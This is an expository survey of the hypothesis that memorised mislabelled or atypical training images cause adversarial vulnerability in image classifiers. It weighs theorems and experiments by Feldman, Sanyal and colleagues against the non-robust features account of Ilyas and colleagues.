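# Adversarial vulnerability and memorised training images in image classifiers

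## Adversarial examples, memorised images and the claim that links them

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or a thousand kinds of animal and object. Modern classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled pictures. Researchers have known since 2013 that an attacker can change a network's answer by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The cause is disputed. One hypothesis is that this happens because the network has memorised a small number of odd or wrongly labelled training pictures.

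Four image datasets are common in this research. MNIST contains handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, over a million training images and a validation set of 50,000 images for checking accuracy.

### Training and attack

A network turns the pixel values of an image into a score for each class, and a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, determines how. Training means choosing those numbers. A loss function L measures how far the network's output for a training image lies from that image's label. The training program then looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all N training images as small as possible. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* by Li, Luo and colleagues (2025)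 gives the standard formula:

θ* = argmin over θ of (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th image, yᵢ is its label and f is the network. The program computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. This procedure is standard training when the images and labels are unaltered.

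An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the same calculus to change the pixels in whatever direction raises the loss. If this works, the result is an adversarial example, an image changed slightly and deliberately so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person sees no relevant difference. A typical worry is that a self-driving car's software could misclassify an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign.

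The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make to an image, usually a limit on each pixel value. Red, green and blue values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each one move up or down by at most eight steps. Some researchers limit the total length of the change instead, which allows large changes to a few pixels. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps that raise the loss. After each step, it moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the limit.

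Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the best attack found within the budget. It can only overestimate robustness, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. For networks from standard training on CIFAR-10, it is close to zero at 8/255, too low to show a modest improvement. Some experiments therefore report the size of the smallest perturbation found that changes the network's answer for a given image. This estimates the distance from the image to the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer switches from one class to another. Memorised images could bring those boundaries closer without changing robust accuracy at a large budget, so whether an experiment finds any effect can depend on which measure it uses.

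### What it means to memorise an image

Label noise means wrong training labels, whether an annotator made a mistake or an experimenter flipped the labels at random. Atypical images have correct labels but look unlike most of their class. Li and colleagues give the example of a lobster half hidden by background clutter, which is atypical, and a crab labelled "lobster", which is label noise.

Most networks come close to fitting every training label, including the wrong ones, which is called interpolation. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that they typically reach 95 to 100% accuracy on their training images even where accuracy on new images is only 50 to 80%. The same methods reach over 90% on ImageNet's training images when all the labels are replaced with random ones, so they can fit labels that follow no pattern. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in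 *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks learn simple shared patterns first and memorise afterwards. They also found that networks fitted to noise leave more images near a decision boundary than networks fitted to real data, an early hint that memorisation and fragility might go together.

To tell whether a network has memorised a particular image, one has to ask what it would have answered without that image. Feldman's memorisation score makes the comparison exact. For a training method A, a training set S and an image xᵢ with label yᵢ:

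mem(A, S, i) = P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, for h from A(S)] − P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, for h from A(S without image i)]

Here h is a trained network, and the probabilities are taken over the random elements of training, such as the starting values of the parameters. Suppose that 95% of networks trained with an image classify it correctly, and 20% of networks trained without it do. The score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, so a correct answer depends mostly on having trained on that image. An ordinary photograph of a common dog scores near 0, because networks can learn to classify it from other dog photographs. "Correct" means matching the label in the dataset. A network that answers "lobster" for the mislabelled crab therefore counts as correct, and since few networks would give that answer without having trained on the image, the image's score is close to 1.

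Feldman points out that the average memorisation score over a dataset equals, in expectation, the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. A network that fits the whole CIFAR-100 training set and gets 76% of new images right therefore has an average score of about 0.24, which "a small number" of images could not produce.

### Why accurate networks memorise

Textbooks treat memorisation as a fault, so Feldman asked why the most accurate training methods memorise so much. He attributed this to the make-up of natural image collections, modelling each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Bird images, for example, show many species, in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so the distribution has a long tail. A sample of n images will therefore contain many subpopulations exactly once.

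Some of those singletons represent groups that each make up about 1/n of all images. Together, these groups account for a significant share of images, and a network that memorises the one example from such a group will be more accurate on the whole group. Other singletons are outliers of a kind that will hardly ever recur, so memorising them barely improves accuracy. The training method cannot distinguish the two kinds from a single example, so the best policy is to memorise both.

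Feldman turns this into an inequality. Let τ₁ be the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has turned up exactly once in the sample. Then:

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the method fails to fit)

He works through an example with 50,000 images and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In this example, τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000 and roughly 17% of the images are singletons. With ten classes, a method that does not fit the singletons adds about 7 percentage points of error to an unavoidable 15. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, suggesting that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

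Feldman's account supports memorising wrong labels only in some cases. If a mislabelled image is the only member of its subpopulation, the learning method has no better guide than the given label and should memorise it. If the image sits among many correctly labelled images of the same kind, the method can infer the right label from them, so on this account memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm. This distinction matters for the memorisation hypothesis. If atypical images cause the vulnerability, an accurate classifier would have to be somewhat fragile, whereas if wrong labels in crowded regions cause it, cleaning the data would address it with almost no loss of accuracy.

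### How many images are memorised, and how many mislabelled

Computing the score directly from its definition would take millions of training runs on a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided this by training each network on a random 70% of the images. Each image is then missing from the training data of about 30% of the networks, so the same batch of networks (4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, 2,000 for ImageNet) can be used to estimate every image's score. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images, or some 400,000, scored 0.3 or more. Few MNIST images scored high, as expected for a dataset with many examples per class and little variety among them. Different network designs of similar accuracy gave similar scores, so a search for images that cause adversarial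 vulnerability would not have to start again with every network.

Feldman and Zhang found that these images contribute more to test accuracy than randomly chosen ones. Removing the high-scoring 32% of ImageNet lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, against 2.6 for a random 32%. On visual inspection, the highest-scoring images were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones, which cannot be distinguished by score alone. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, also notes that a useless or mislabelled image can have the same score as a valuable rare one, and that only their effect on other images separates them.

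*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged image to five crowd workers. A label counted as an error when fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The study found 15 errors in MNIST, 54 in CIFAR-10 and 585 in CIFAR-100, whose test sets have 10,000 images each, and 2,916 among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. These counts are lower bounds because nobody checked the unflagged images, and *LEMoN* (2024) shows mislabelled CIFAR images that the flagging missed.

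*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer and much higher figure for ImageNet. After trained annotators went through the entire validation set, the share of wrong labels was put at about 12%, which includes the 3.8% of images that show none of the thousand classes.

| Dataset | Training images | Memorised training images | Wrong labels in test or validation set | Wrong training labels, if the rate were the same |
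|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | few | 0.15% | about 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | no figure | 0.54% | about 270 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 36% (score above 0.25) | 5.85% | about 2,900 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 32% (score 0.3 or more) | about 12% | about 150,000 |

The last column is arithmetic and deserves some suspicion. All the checked images came from test or validation sets, but networks memorise training images, and Volkov and colleagues make no claim about those. The two sets differ visibly in ImageNet. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found that the "canoe" class contains only kayaks in the validation set but mostly canoes in the training set.

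Kisel and colleagues also explain how so many label errors got into ImageNet. The crowd workers who built it saw a picture with a proposed label and only had to confirm that the object was there, without being offered similar classes to choose between. An automatic check suggested that nearly a quarter of the training images in the "tiger cat" class are tigers, which have a class of their own. These are wrong labels in a crowded region, and Feldman's argument gives no reason to keep them. "Laptop" and "notebook", however, are two classes for what is now one object. Which of the two labels a given machine carries is nearly random, so a network can fit it only by memorising, even though the photograph is typical and the label defensible.

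Wrong labels seem to be concentrated among difficult images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a test set of images that classifiers tend to get wrong. About 32% of its ImageNet images that could be matched and decided have no correct label. In an earlier relabelling, raters had rejected every proposed class for 39% of the matched images, compared with 6% of the whole validation set. Human labelling errors also differ from synthetic ones. On CIFAR-10, *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) found low memorisation scores for a larger proportion of synthetic wrong labels than of wrong labels supplied by crowd workers. Experiments that flip labels at random may therefore not reflect the effects of real errors.

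Whether "a small number" is plausible depends on the dataset and on which images are blamed. Mislabelled images are few, with perhaps a hundred in MNIST and a few hundred in CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, memorised images make up about a third of the training set, so the hypothesis can hold there only if a small fraction of them causes nearly all the vulnerability. If the hypothesis is right, these counts also suggest that networks trained on MNIST, which has so little to memorise, should be far harder to attack than networks trained on CIFAR-100. Comparing the two would be a weak test, though, because black-and-white digits differ from colour photographs in many other ways.

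### Three versions of the claim

The memorisation hypothesis is that a small number of memorised training images causes most of a classifier's adversarial vulnerability. This can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The boldest version of the claim, the single-set version, is that a network would be much more robust if it were trained without one small set of images, which is the same for every attack. This version is the easiest to refute, at least in principle, because researchers could find the set, delete it, retrain the network and attack it again. But memorisation is relative to the rest of the training set, which complicates the test. Li and colleagues describe a finding from privacy research in which removing the training images most exposed to a privacy attack left previously safe images exposed. Deleting memorised images may likewise create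 new exceptions among those that remain.

In the per-attack version of the claim, each adversarial example traces back to a few training images, but different attacks trace back to different ones. This does not imply the single-set version. If an attack on each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images depended on five training images, and no two attacks shared any, the attacks would together depend on all 50,000 training images. Deleting any small group would then barely improve overall robustness, even if the claim were true of each attack. Feldman and Zhang's work offers a partial precedent from unattacked images. They measured influence, the change in a model's behaviour on one input when a training image is added or removed, and looked for strong effects of memorised images on test images of the same class. On ImageNet they found 1,462 test images that depended heavily on at least one memorised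 training image, 1,298 of them on exactly one. These make up under 3% of the test set, and the results do not show whether attacked images behave the same way.

The contributory version makes the most modest claim, that memorised images add to a vulnerability that also has other causes. If cleaning the data raised robust accuracy by a few points, that would support this version and count against the single-set version. The contributory version is hard to refute, and for the same reason it does not explain very much.

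Two recent surveys reach different conclusions about memorisation and adversarial vulnerability, but the conclusions are compatible, because memorisation could do some harm without being the source of the vulnerability. In *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) conclude that memorisation is not the source. They acknowledge that relevant studies are lacking, and they infer their conclusion from earlier work that attributed the vulnerability to other causes. Li and colleagues state that memorising mislabelled images hurts robustness. They cite an experiment with adversarial training, which fits a network to attacked versions of its training images, generated afresh during training. The images that these networks got wrong and networks from standard training got right had higher memorisation scores than the training set as a whole. This is evidence that robust networks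 leave unusual images unfitted, but it does not show that fitting them made the other networks vulnerable, since the attacked versions of unusual images may be harder to learn.

The earlier work that Wei and colleagues rely on belongs to the first of two rival accounts, in which attacks exploit non-robust features. These are patterns spread across the whole dataset that predict the label on ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse. The second account attributes the fragility to the geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions and to the kind of solution that training tends to reach, regardless of which individual images are in the training set.

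## The case that memorised images are the cause

Suppose a training set contains a photograph of a crab labelled "lobster". A network that interpolates the training data classifies that photograph as a lobster. Because its class scores change gradually as the pixels change, it also classifies images in at least a small region around the photograph as lobsters. An attacker can then take a correctly labelled photograph of a very similar crab and change its pixels slightly to move it into that region. The network misclassifies the altered picture, although it still shows a crab. This is the mechanism behind the memorisation hypothesis, and researchers have proved two versions of it.

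### Why the wrong answers are rare but close by

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, call the region around a wrongly labelled example its "basin of attraction". They argue that a method can fit every noisy label and still classify new examples well because these basins take up almost no space. One method they analysed joins the training examples into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three). It predicts the label of a point inside a simplex by blending the labels at the corners, and a corner's weight grows as the point approaches it. If a single corner has the wrong label, the method errs only where that corner has more than half the weight. In d dimensions, that region is 1/2^d of the simplex, or about one part in a million when d is 20.

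The region around a mislabelled corner is tiny, but a point moving straight towards that corner from any other enters the region halfway along. Random changes therefore almost never produce the wrong answer, whereas an attack that searches for the right direction can find it. Neural networks likewise tolerate random noise in an image but fail under PGD. *Fit without fear* (2021), a survey of interpolation, compares such regions to the raisins in raisin bread, which are everywhere but fill hardly any of the loaf.

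Belkin and colleagues turn this into a theorem about training sets that grow without limit. The main assumptions are that labels have some chance of being wrong at every point of the input space, and that the interpolating method is consistent, meaning that the share of new examples on which it disagrees with the best possible classifier shrinks to zero as the training set grows. Under these assumptions, the probability that every point of the input space lies within any fixed distance, however small, of a point where the two classifiers disagree still approaches one.

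The proof starts by covering the input space with finitely many balls of radius ε. With enough training examples, every ball very likely contains a mislabelled one, which an interpolating classifier gets wrong. Every point then shares a ball with a mislabelled example, so it is at most 2ε from an input the classifier misclassifies.

This holds for any amount of label noise, but it gives no number for a dataset of a particular size. The required n depends on ε and the data distribution, and could be far larger than any real training set.

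### A bound for a finite training set

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved a version that does give a number. It concerns adversarial error, the share of new images for which some point within the perturbation budget gets the wrong answer. Adversarial error is what remains when one subtracts robust accuracy from 100%, provided that the attack is perfect. Their Theorem 1 uses these symbols:

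- ζ is a finite set of points, and |ζ| is how many there are. Each point is the centre of a ball of radius ρ.
- c₁ is a lower limit on the share of all images that lie inside at least one ball.
- c₂ sets a minimum for each ball separately: every ball holds at least c₂/|ζ| of all images.
- η is the probability that a training label gets flipped, independently of the image.
- m is the number of training images, drawn at random.
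- δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails.

The theorem also requires that each ball contain images of only one true class. If the training set is large enough, namely

m ≥ (|ζ| / (η c₂)) × ln(|ζ| / δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m training labels has an adversarial error of at least c₁ at a perturbation budget of 2ρ.

To prove it, take one ball. A random training image falls inside with probability at least c₂/|ζ|, and its label flips with probability η. The two events are independent, so the chance of drawing a mislabelled image inside this ball is at least ηc₂/|ζ| per draw. The chance that m draws produce none is then at most

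(1 − ηc₂/|ζ|)^m ≤ exp(−ηc₂m/|ζ|).

When m is the required size, the right-hand side is at most δ/|ζ|. The chance that at least one of the |ζ| balls lacks a mislabelled training image is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every ball contains a mislabelled training image.

Any two points in a ball of radius ρ are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker with a budget of 2ρ can move any new image in the ball to the mislabelled training image there. The classifier assigns that point the flipped label, which is also wrong for the new image because the ball contains only one true class. The attack therefore works on every image in every ball, and the balls hold at least a fraction c₁ of all images.

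A worked case, purely illustrative, shows how few wrong labels this can take. Let all images fall into ten equally likely balls of one class each, so that |ζ| = 10 and c₁ = c₂ = 1. Let 1% of labels flip, and ask for 95% confidence, so that η = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The bound is then

m ≥ (10 / 0.01) × ln(10 / 0.05) = 1,000 × ln 200 ≈ 5,300.

About 53 of these 5,300 training images have wrong labels, and every test image is vulnerable. One wrong label per ball would be enough, but labels are flipped at random, and an average of about five per ball makes it unlikely that any ball has none. The noise rate does not affect the figure of 53. At a rate of 0.1%, the bound requires ten times as many training images but still about 53 wrong labels. The number of wrong labels depends on how many balls it takes to hold the data and how evenly the data fill them, so wrong labels on a very small share of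 a large dataset could in principle make every test image vulnerable.

Real images are not known to fall into such balls. Each ball has to be as wide as the perturbation budget, so at 8/255 two images in the same ball can differ by at most eight steps at any pixel. Photographs of two different crabs differ by far more than that. Sanyal, the lead author of the 2020 paper, later called the conditions on the balls "extremely strong" in a 2022 paper with Paleka, *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*. Paleka and Sanyal compared distances between CIFAR-10 images and found that images of different classes are not much further apart than images of the same class, which makes large single-class balls doubtful. They also proved a more general theorem that drops both conditions.

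The theorem is conservative in one respect, though. It covers even a classifier that is wrong only at the exact points of its mislabelled training images, so that an attack must land on one of them. A trained network is unlikely to be like that. Sanyal and colleagues remark that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would make them. Those who favour the memorisation hypothesis can answer that a real network extends each wrong label to a wide region around the image, so an attack only has to get near it. But the remark would also be true if most of the vulnerability had nothing to do with wrong labels.

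### Experiments with flipped digits

In the 2020 paper, Sanyal and colleagues test the mechanism on a dataset built from two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They made 4,000 training images by copying one or the other and adding random noise to each pixel. They then flipped a chosen fraction of the labels, trained a small network, aiming for zero training error, and attacked it using 400-step PGD with a budget of 64/255. This is eight times the usual budget for colour photographs, but a budget of about this size is common on MNIST.

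The result depended on the amount of pixel noise. With little noise, the copies of each digit were almost identical, and the network could not give two nearly identical images different labels, so it did not fit the flipped labels. Both its ordinary test error and its adversarial error stayed low. With more noise, the network could tell the copies apart by their random specks and memorised every flipped label. Test error then rose, and adversarial error rose more. At a noise variance of 1, test error stayed near zero for a range of flip rates while adversarial error rose sharply.

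In the comparison between low and high pixel noise, the same flipped labels did little harm when the network failed to memorise them. The network had to fit the wrong labels for them to do much harm, as the memorisation hypothesis requires.

However, the experiment follows the theorem less closely than it appears to. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the budget suggests, then at a noise variance of 1 two noisy copies of the same digit differ by more than 64/255 at about six pixels in seven. In that case, an attack within the budget could not have reached a mislabelled training image, as the proof of Theorem 1 requires it to. Either the basins around those images were wide, or fitting the flipped labels made the network fragile in some more general way. Memorisation would be a cause in both cases, but an attack could be traced back to particular images only if the basins were wide.

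Sanyal and colleagues repeated the test on the full MNIST dataset with a larger, convolutional network (the standard type for images). They gave random labels to some randomly chosen training images and ran PGD attacks with several budgets. Adversarial error again rose sharply as the share of randomly labelled images grew, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly.

These experiments show that adding wrong labels makes a network easier to attack, but they don't measure how much of an ordinary network's vulnerability comes from the wrong labels already in its data. Northcutt and colleagues put the rate of wrong labels in the MNIST test set at 0.15%, and an effect that is obvious when an experimenter corrupts a large share of the labels could be very small at that rate.

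### Where the attacked images end up

For the two-image dataset, Sanyal and colleagues also examined the activations that the network's last layer uses to compute the class scores. They plotted these in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most. Most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images. For instance, a 0 that the attack had made the network classify as a 1 typically lay beside the training 0s whose labels had been flipped to 1.

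Some of this clustering is expected, because the last layer separates the classes with a flat boundary and everything the network classifies as "1" lies on the same side. It is more informative that the attacked 0s sat near the mislabelled 0s and not among the genuine 1s, which are also on that side. This fits the idea that the attack moves images into basins around wrong labels. It would also fit a more ordinary explanation, that both groups are pictures of a 0 that have only just crossed the boundary and so have similar representations in the network.

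Plots from different stages of training also show that vulnerability grew while the network was memorising. By iteration 20, the network classified the correctly labelled training images well but had not yet fitted the flipped ones. By iteration 160, it had fitted them all, and there were far more adversarial examples. Other things change between iterations 20 and 160, so the cleanest control would be a network trained for 160 iterations on correct labels. The curves for different flip rates partly make up for the lack of this control, because they compare networks that had all reached zero training error but differed in how many labels were wrong.

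### From random flips to real label errors

Later work has extended the effect to colour photographs. Paleka and Sanyal reprint curves from the 2021 version of the study, which show adversarial error on CIFAR-10 again rising with the share of randomly flipped labels. They estimate from the curves that at a perturbation limit of 0.004, about 1/255, flipping 10% of labels is enough to produce an adversarial error of around 80%. At a quarter of that limit, reaching that error takes a flip rate of about 70%. Both limits are far below 8/255, at which networks from standard training fail on nearly every image whether or not any labels were flipped.

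The most important qualification is that the harm from fitting wrong labels depends on the kind of error. Paleka and Sanyal also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the original labels, labels from human annotators, and labels with random errors at the same rate as the human ones, in each case until the network fitted every training label. The human labels were the majority choice of three annotators per image, and about 9% were wrong on CIFAR-10 and about 40% on CIFAR-100. On both datasets, random errors reduced robustness more than human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

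Human labelling errors may do less harm than random label flips because a wrong label endangers correctly labelled images near it, and people tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours. In support of this, Paleka and Sanyal found that images mislabelled by annotators had higher memorisation scores than the average CIFAR-10 image. A random flip is more likely to hit a typical image, which has many neighbours.

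This explanation preserves the mechanism but weakens the hypothesis somewhat. Nine per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set is about 4,500 images. If fitting 4,500 human errors leaves robustness almost unchanged, the few hundred wrong labels probably present in the original training set cannot cause most of the classifier's vulnerability, unless they happen to lie where they do much more harm. A defender of the hypothesis therefore has to attribute most of the vulnerability, at least on CIFAR-10, to atypical images with correct labels.

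In principle, the same mechanism applies to atypical images. Suppose an image of a lobster half hidden by clutter is closer in pixel values to the crabs in the training set than to the other lobsters. A network that memorises it must create a small "lobster" region among the crabs. The lobster's label is correct, but nearby crab images are as vulnerable as if it were wrong. Sanyal and colleagues illustrate this by drawing non-overlapping circles of different sizes in a plane, giving each one a colour, and training networks to predict a point's colour from its position. The small circles, which held few training points, represented rare subpopulations. Standard training classified every circle correctly but left very thin margins around many of them. Adversarial training gave the large circles wider margins but failed to fit the small ones.

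A plane is a poor model of a space with 3,072 dimensions, and the evidence from real images is mixed. Li and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues divided atypical images into benign and harmful ones during adversarial training. Fitting the benign ones raised accuracy on ordinary images and had very little effect on robustness. If that also holds for standard training, only some atypical images can cause adversarial vulnerability, and the memorisation score does not distinguish them from the others.

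Overfitting is called "benign" when a network fits noisy labels and still does well on new images, though the 2020 paper's title casts doubt on that description. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, found that a ResNet (a common type of image network) overfits benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. On larger and more varied datasets, fitting noise can therefore also reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

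### What the account predicts

If memorised wrong labels cause the vulnerability, removing the images with those labels and retraining should make a network more robust, while removing the same number of images at random should not. Test images close to a removed image should become harder to attack, with no change for those far from any removed image.

However, removing only some of the mislabelled images might achieve very little. In the worked case with ten balls, each ball contains an average of about 5.3 mislabelled images, and a single one is enough to make the whole ball vulnerable. Removing half of them at random would still leave about 93% of test images vulnerable, and removing nine in ten would leave about 41%. An experiment that removes only some of the mislabelled images and finds no improvement is therefore weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks.

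Sanyal and colleagues call label noise one of the causes of adversarial vulnerability. They state that removing noisy labels is not sufficient for robustness, partly because standard training also favours decision boundaries that are too simple. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version of *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2021) keeps that statement. They therefore support the contributory version of the hypothesis. The single-set version goes further than their paper, which is the main experimental paper in favour of the hypothesis.

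If memorised images cause adversarial vulnerability, stopping training early should also reduce it. Networks memorise mostly late in training, so vulnerability should rise mainly then, as it did between iterations 20 and 160. Sanyal and colleagues suggest this is one reason early stopping worked as a defence in other studies. Stopping early should not reduce vulnerability on a dataset with nothing to memorise.

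Early stopping also points to a possible weakness in the hypothesis. *Fit without fear* notes that in practice people rarely train neural networks to exact interpolation and usually stop once performance on held-out data stops improving. The two theorems do not apply as stated to a network that has not fitted its wrong labels. If such networks are nearly as easy to attack as fully fitted ones, memorised label errors cannot be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability.

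The sharpest prediction is that adversarial examples should transfer, meaning fool a network they were not designed for, much more often between networks trained on the same images than between networks trained on different ones. If two networks are trained on separate halves of a dataset, each half has its own mislabelled and atypical images, so the basins lie in different places. A change that pushes a picture into a basin of one network should usually miss those of the other. Both networks may be equally vulnerable, but to different perturbations. Networks trained on the same images should share many basins.

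Systematic label errors are an exception. If tigers are as common in ImageNet's "tiger cat" class as Kisel and colleagues' check suggested, networks trained on two random halves of the dataset would both learn to confuse the two classes. Random mistakes and one-off oddities do not repeat across the halves. If most of a dataset's errors are random or one-off, frequent transfer between networks that share no training images would be hard to explain by memorisation.

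## The case that attacks use patterns shared by the whole dataset

The main alternative to the memorisation hypothesis is that adversarial examples arise from patterns that networks learn correctly. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that standard training makes a network use any pattern that lowers the loss, including non-robust features that people cannot perceive, and that an attacker can then reverse these features. On this account, a perturbation that makes a network classify a crab as a lobster adds a faint pattern found in lobster photographs generally, and no particular training image is responsible.

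### Features that predict the label and features that survive an attack

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, for instance a score for how furry the image looks. They rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

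E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over images and labels drawn from the data distribution. In other words, f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if that tendency survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here δ is the perturbation and Δ(x) is the set of perturbations that the budget allows for image x. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ well above 0 but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. An attacker can therefore make it point to the wrong class on average.

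An invented example shows how a feature can be both useful and fragile. Suppose that in one class each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-sized image is, on average, two steps (out of 255) above or below mid-grey, following a fixed pattern, and that the other class has the inverse pattern. Each value also varies independently with a standard deviation of 50 steps, so a single value is almost useless for telling the classes apart. But adding up every value's difference from mid-grey, with the sign flipped where the first class's pattern is darker, gives a total that averages +6,144 for the first class and −6,144 for the other, with a standard deviation of about 2,770. The sign of the total is right for nearly 99% of images, and after rescaling, the feature has a ρ of about 0.91. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8 steps can shift the total by 24,576, four times the average signal,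 which lowers the second expectation to about −2.7. Real pixel values are not independent, so the numbers only illustrate the arithmetic.

In the simplest loss function that Ilyas and colleagues consider, a feature's contribution depends only on how well it predicts the label, so standard training does not favour a robust feature over an equally predictive non-robust one. Adversarial training favours the robust feature because an attacker can raise the loss by reversing the non-robust feature's correlation with the label.

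### Training a network on perturbations alone

To find out whether perturbations carry general information about a class, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which little else did. The procedure on CIFAR-10 was as follows:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 on the ordinary images by standard training.
2. They assigned each training image a target class. In one version they picked it at random, and in the other they always took the next class in the list, so that every dog got the target "frog".
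3. They ran a 100-step PGD attack on each image to make the network answer with the target class. The total length of the change was at most 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image, this is little more than two steps out of 255 per value.
4. They replaced the image's label with the target class.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and new labels, then tested it on the ordinary test images with their ordinary labels.

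To a person, every image in the next-class version is mislabelled. A network trained on it still classified 43.7% of the ordinary test images correctly, and one trained on the random-target version classified 63.3% correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. On a separate test set that other researchers had collected to imitate CIFAR-10, the two networks scored 44% and 55%. Ilyas and colleagues also got 64.4% and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, but those figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original classes pooled into the nine are breeds of dog.

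The next-class version is the stricter test. When targets are random, an attack can slightly strengthen a visible feature of the target class, and a network could learn from that. In the next-class version, visible features are consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that learned what dogs look like would call them frogs and score close to zero on the ordinary test set. Ilyas and colleagues found that their network gave the next-class answer for only 16.2% of test images, so it relied more on the invisible patterns than on the visible ones.

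They then repeated the procedure with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network, and the result reversed. A network trained on the resulting images gave the right answer for 5.8% of test images and the next-class answer for 65.5%. Relabelling alone therefore does not teach a network to classify ordinary images, and the perturbations have to come from a network that uses non-robust features.

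In a companion experiment, the researchers tried to remove those features. To rebuild each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same last-layer activations for it as for the original. Standard training on the rebuilt images gave a robust accuracy of 48.2% against changes of length 0.25, compared with 4.5% after standard training on the originals. Adversarial training reached 82.5%. Each rebuilt image kept the label of the original training image, even if that label was wrong, so the number of label errors did not change. A defender of the memorisation hypothesis would have to say that the rebuilding made those errors much less harmful to fit.

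### Why echoes of a few images would not teach this

If attacks on the first network worked by moving pictures into basins around mislabelled or odd training images, the perturbation that turned a dog into a "frog" would carry traces of one such image. The new network would learn to label any picture with those traces "frog", which would not help on the test set because ordinary photographs of frogs do not contain them. The only general pattern left in the next-class training set would be the visible one, which leads to wrong answers. The new network should therefore have scored near zero, but it scored 43.7%.

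Because the experiment pools 50,000 perturbations, its result could have another explanation. If each perturbation echoed a few training images, and different perturbations echoed different ones, the new network would be trained on traces of a great many images and might learn general features of frogs from them. The per-attack version of the claim could still hold if the echoed images were ordinary frogs. But the memorisation hypothesis attributes vulnerability to unusual images, which a network mostly gets wrong when trained only on the others. Traces of those images are unlikely to produce a pattern that works on frogs in general.

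The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the single-set version, somewhat weaker evidence against the per-attack version, and little evidence against the contributory version. Ilyas and colleagues state in a footnote that their findings do not rule out other causes of adversarial vulnerability.

### Transfer between networks that share no training images

The account also explains why attacks transfer between networks. If the features belong to the data, two networks trained on the same kind of images will learn similar features, and an attack that reverses them in one network will often work on the other. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class dataset. The designs that then scored higher on the ordinary test set were also fooled more often, after standard training, by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This fits their account, but all the networks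 in that comparison had learned from the same CIFAR-10 images, so shared basins around memorised images could also have produced the transfer.

Networks with no training images in common provide a better test. "Intriguing properties of neural networks", the 2013 paper that first described adversarial examples, reports such a test on MNIST. The researchers split the training images in half, trained two small networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network on the second, then looked for the smallest changes that would fool each one. Between 5 and 8% of the resulting examples also fooled a network trained on the other half, while random noise of similar size caused errors on 2 to 3% of images. Enlarging the changes by about two-thirds raised the transfer rate to between 22 and 50%, while random noise still caused errors on under 3%.

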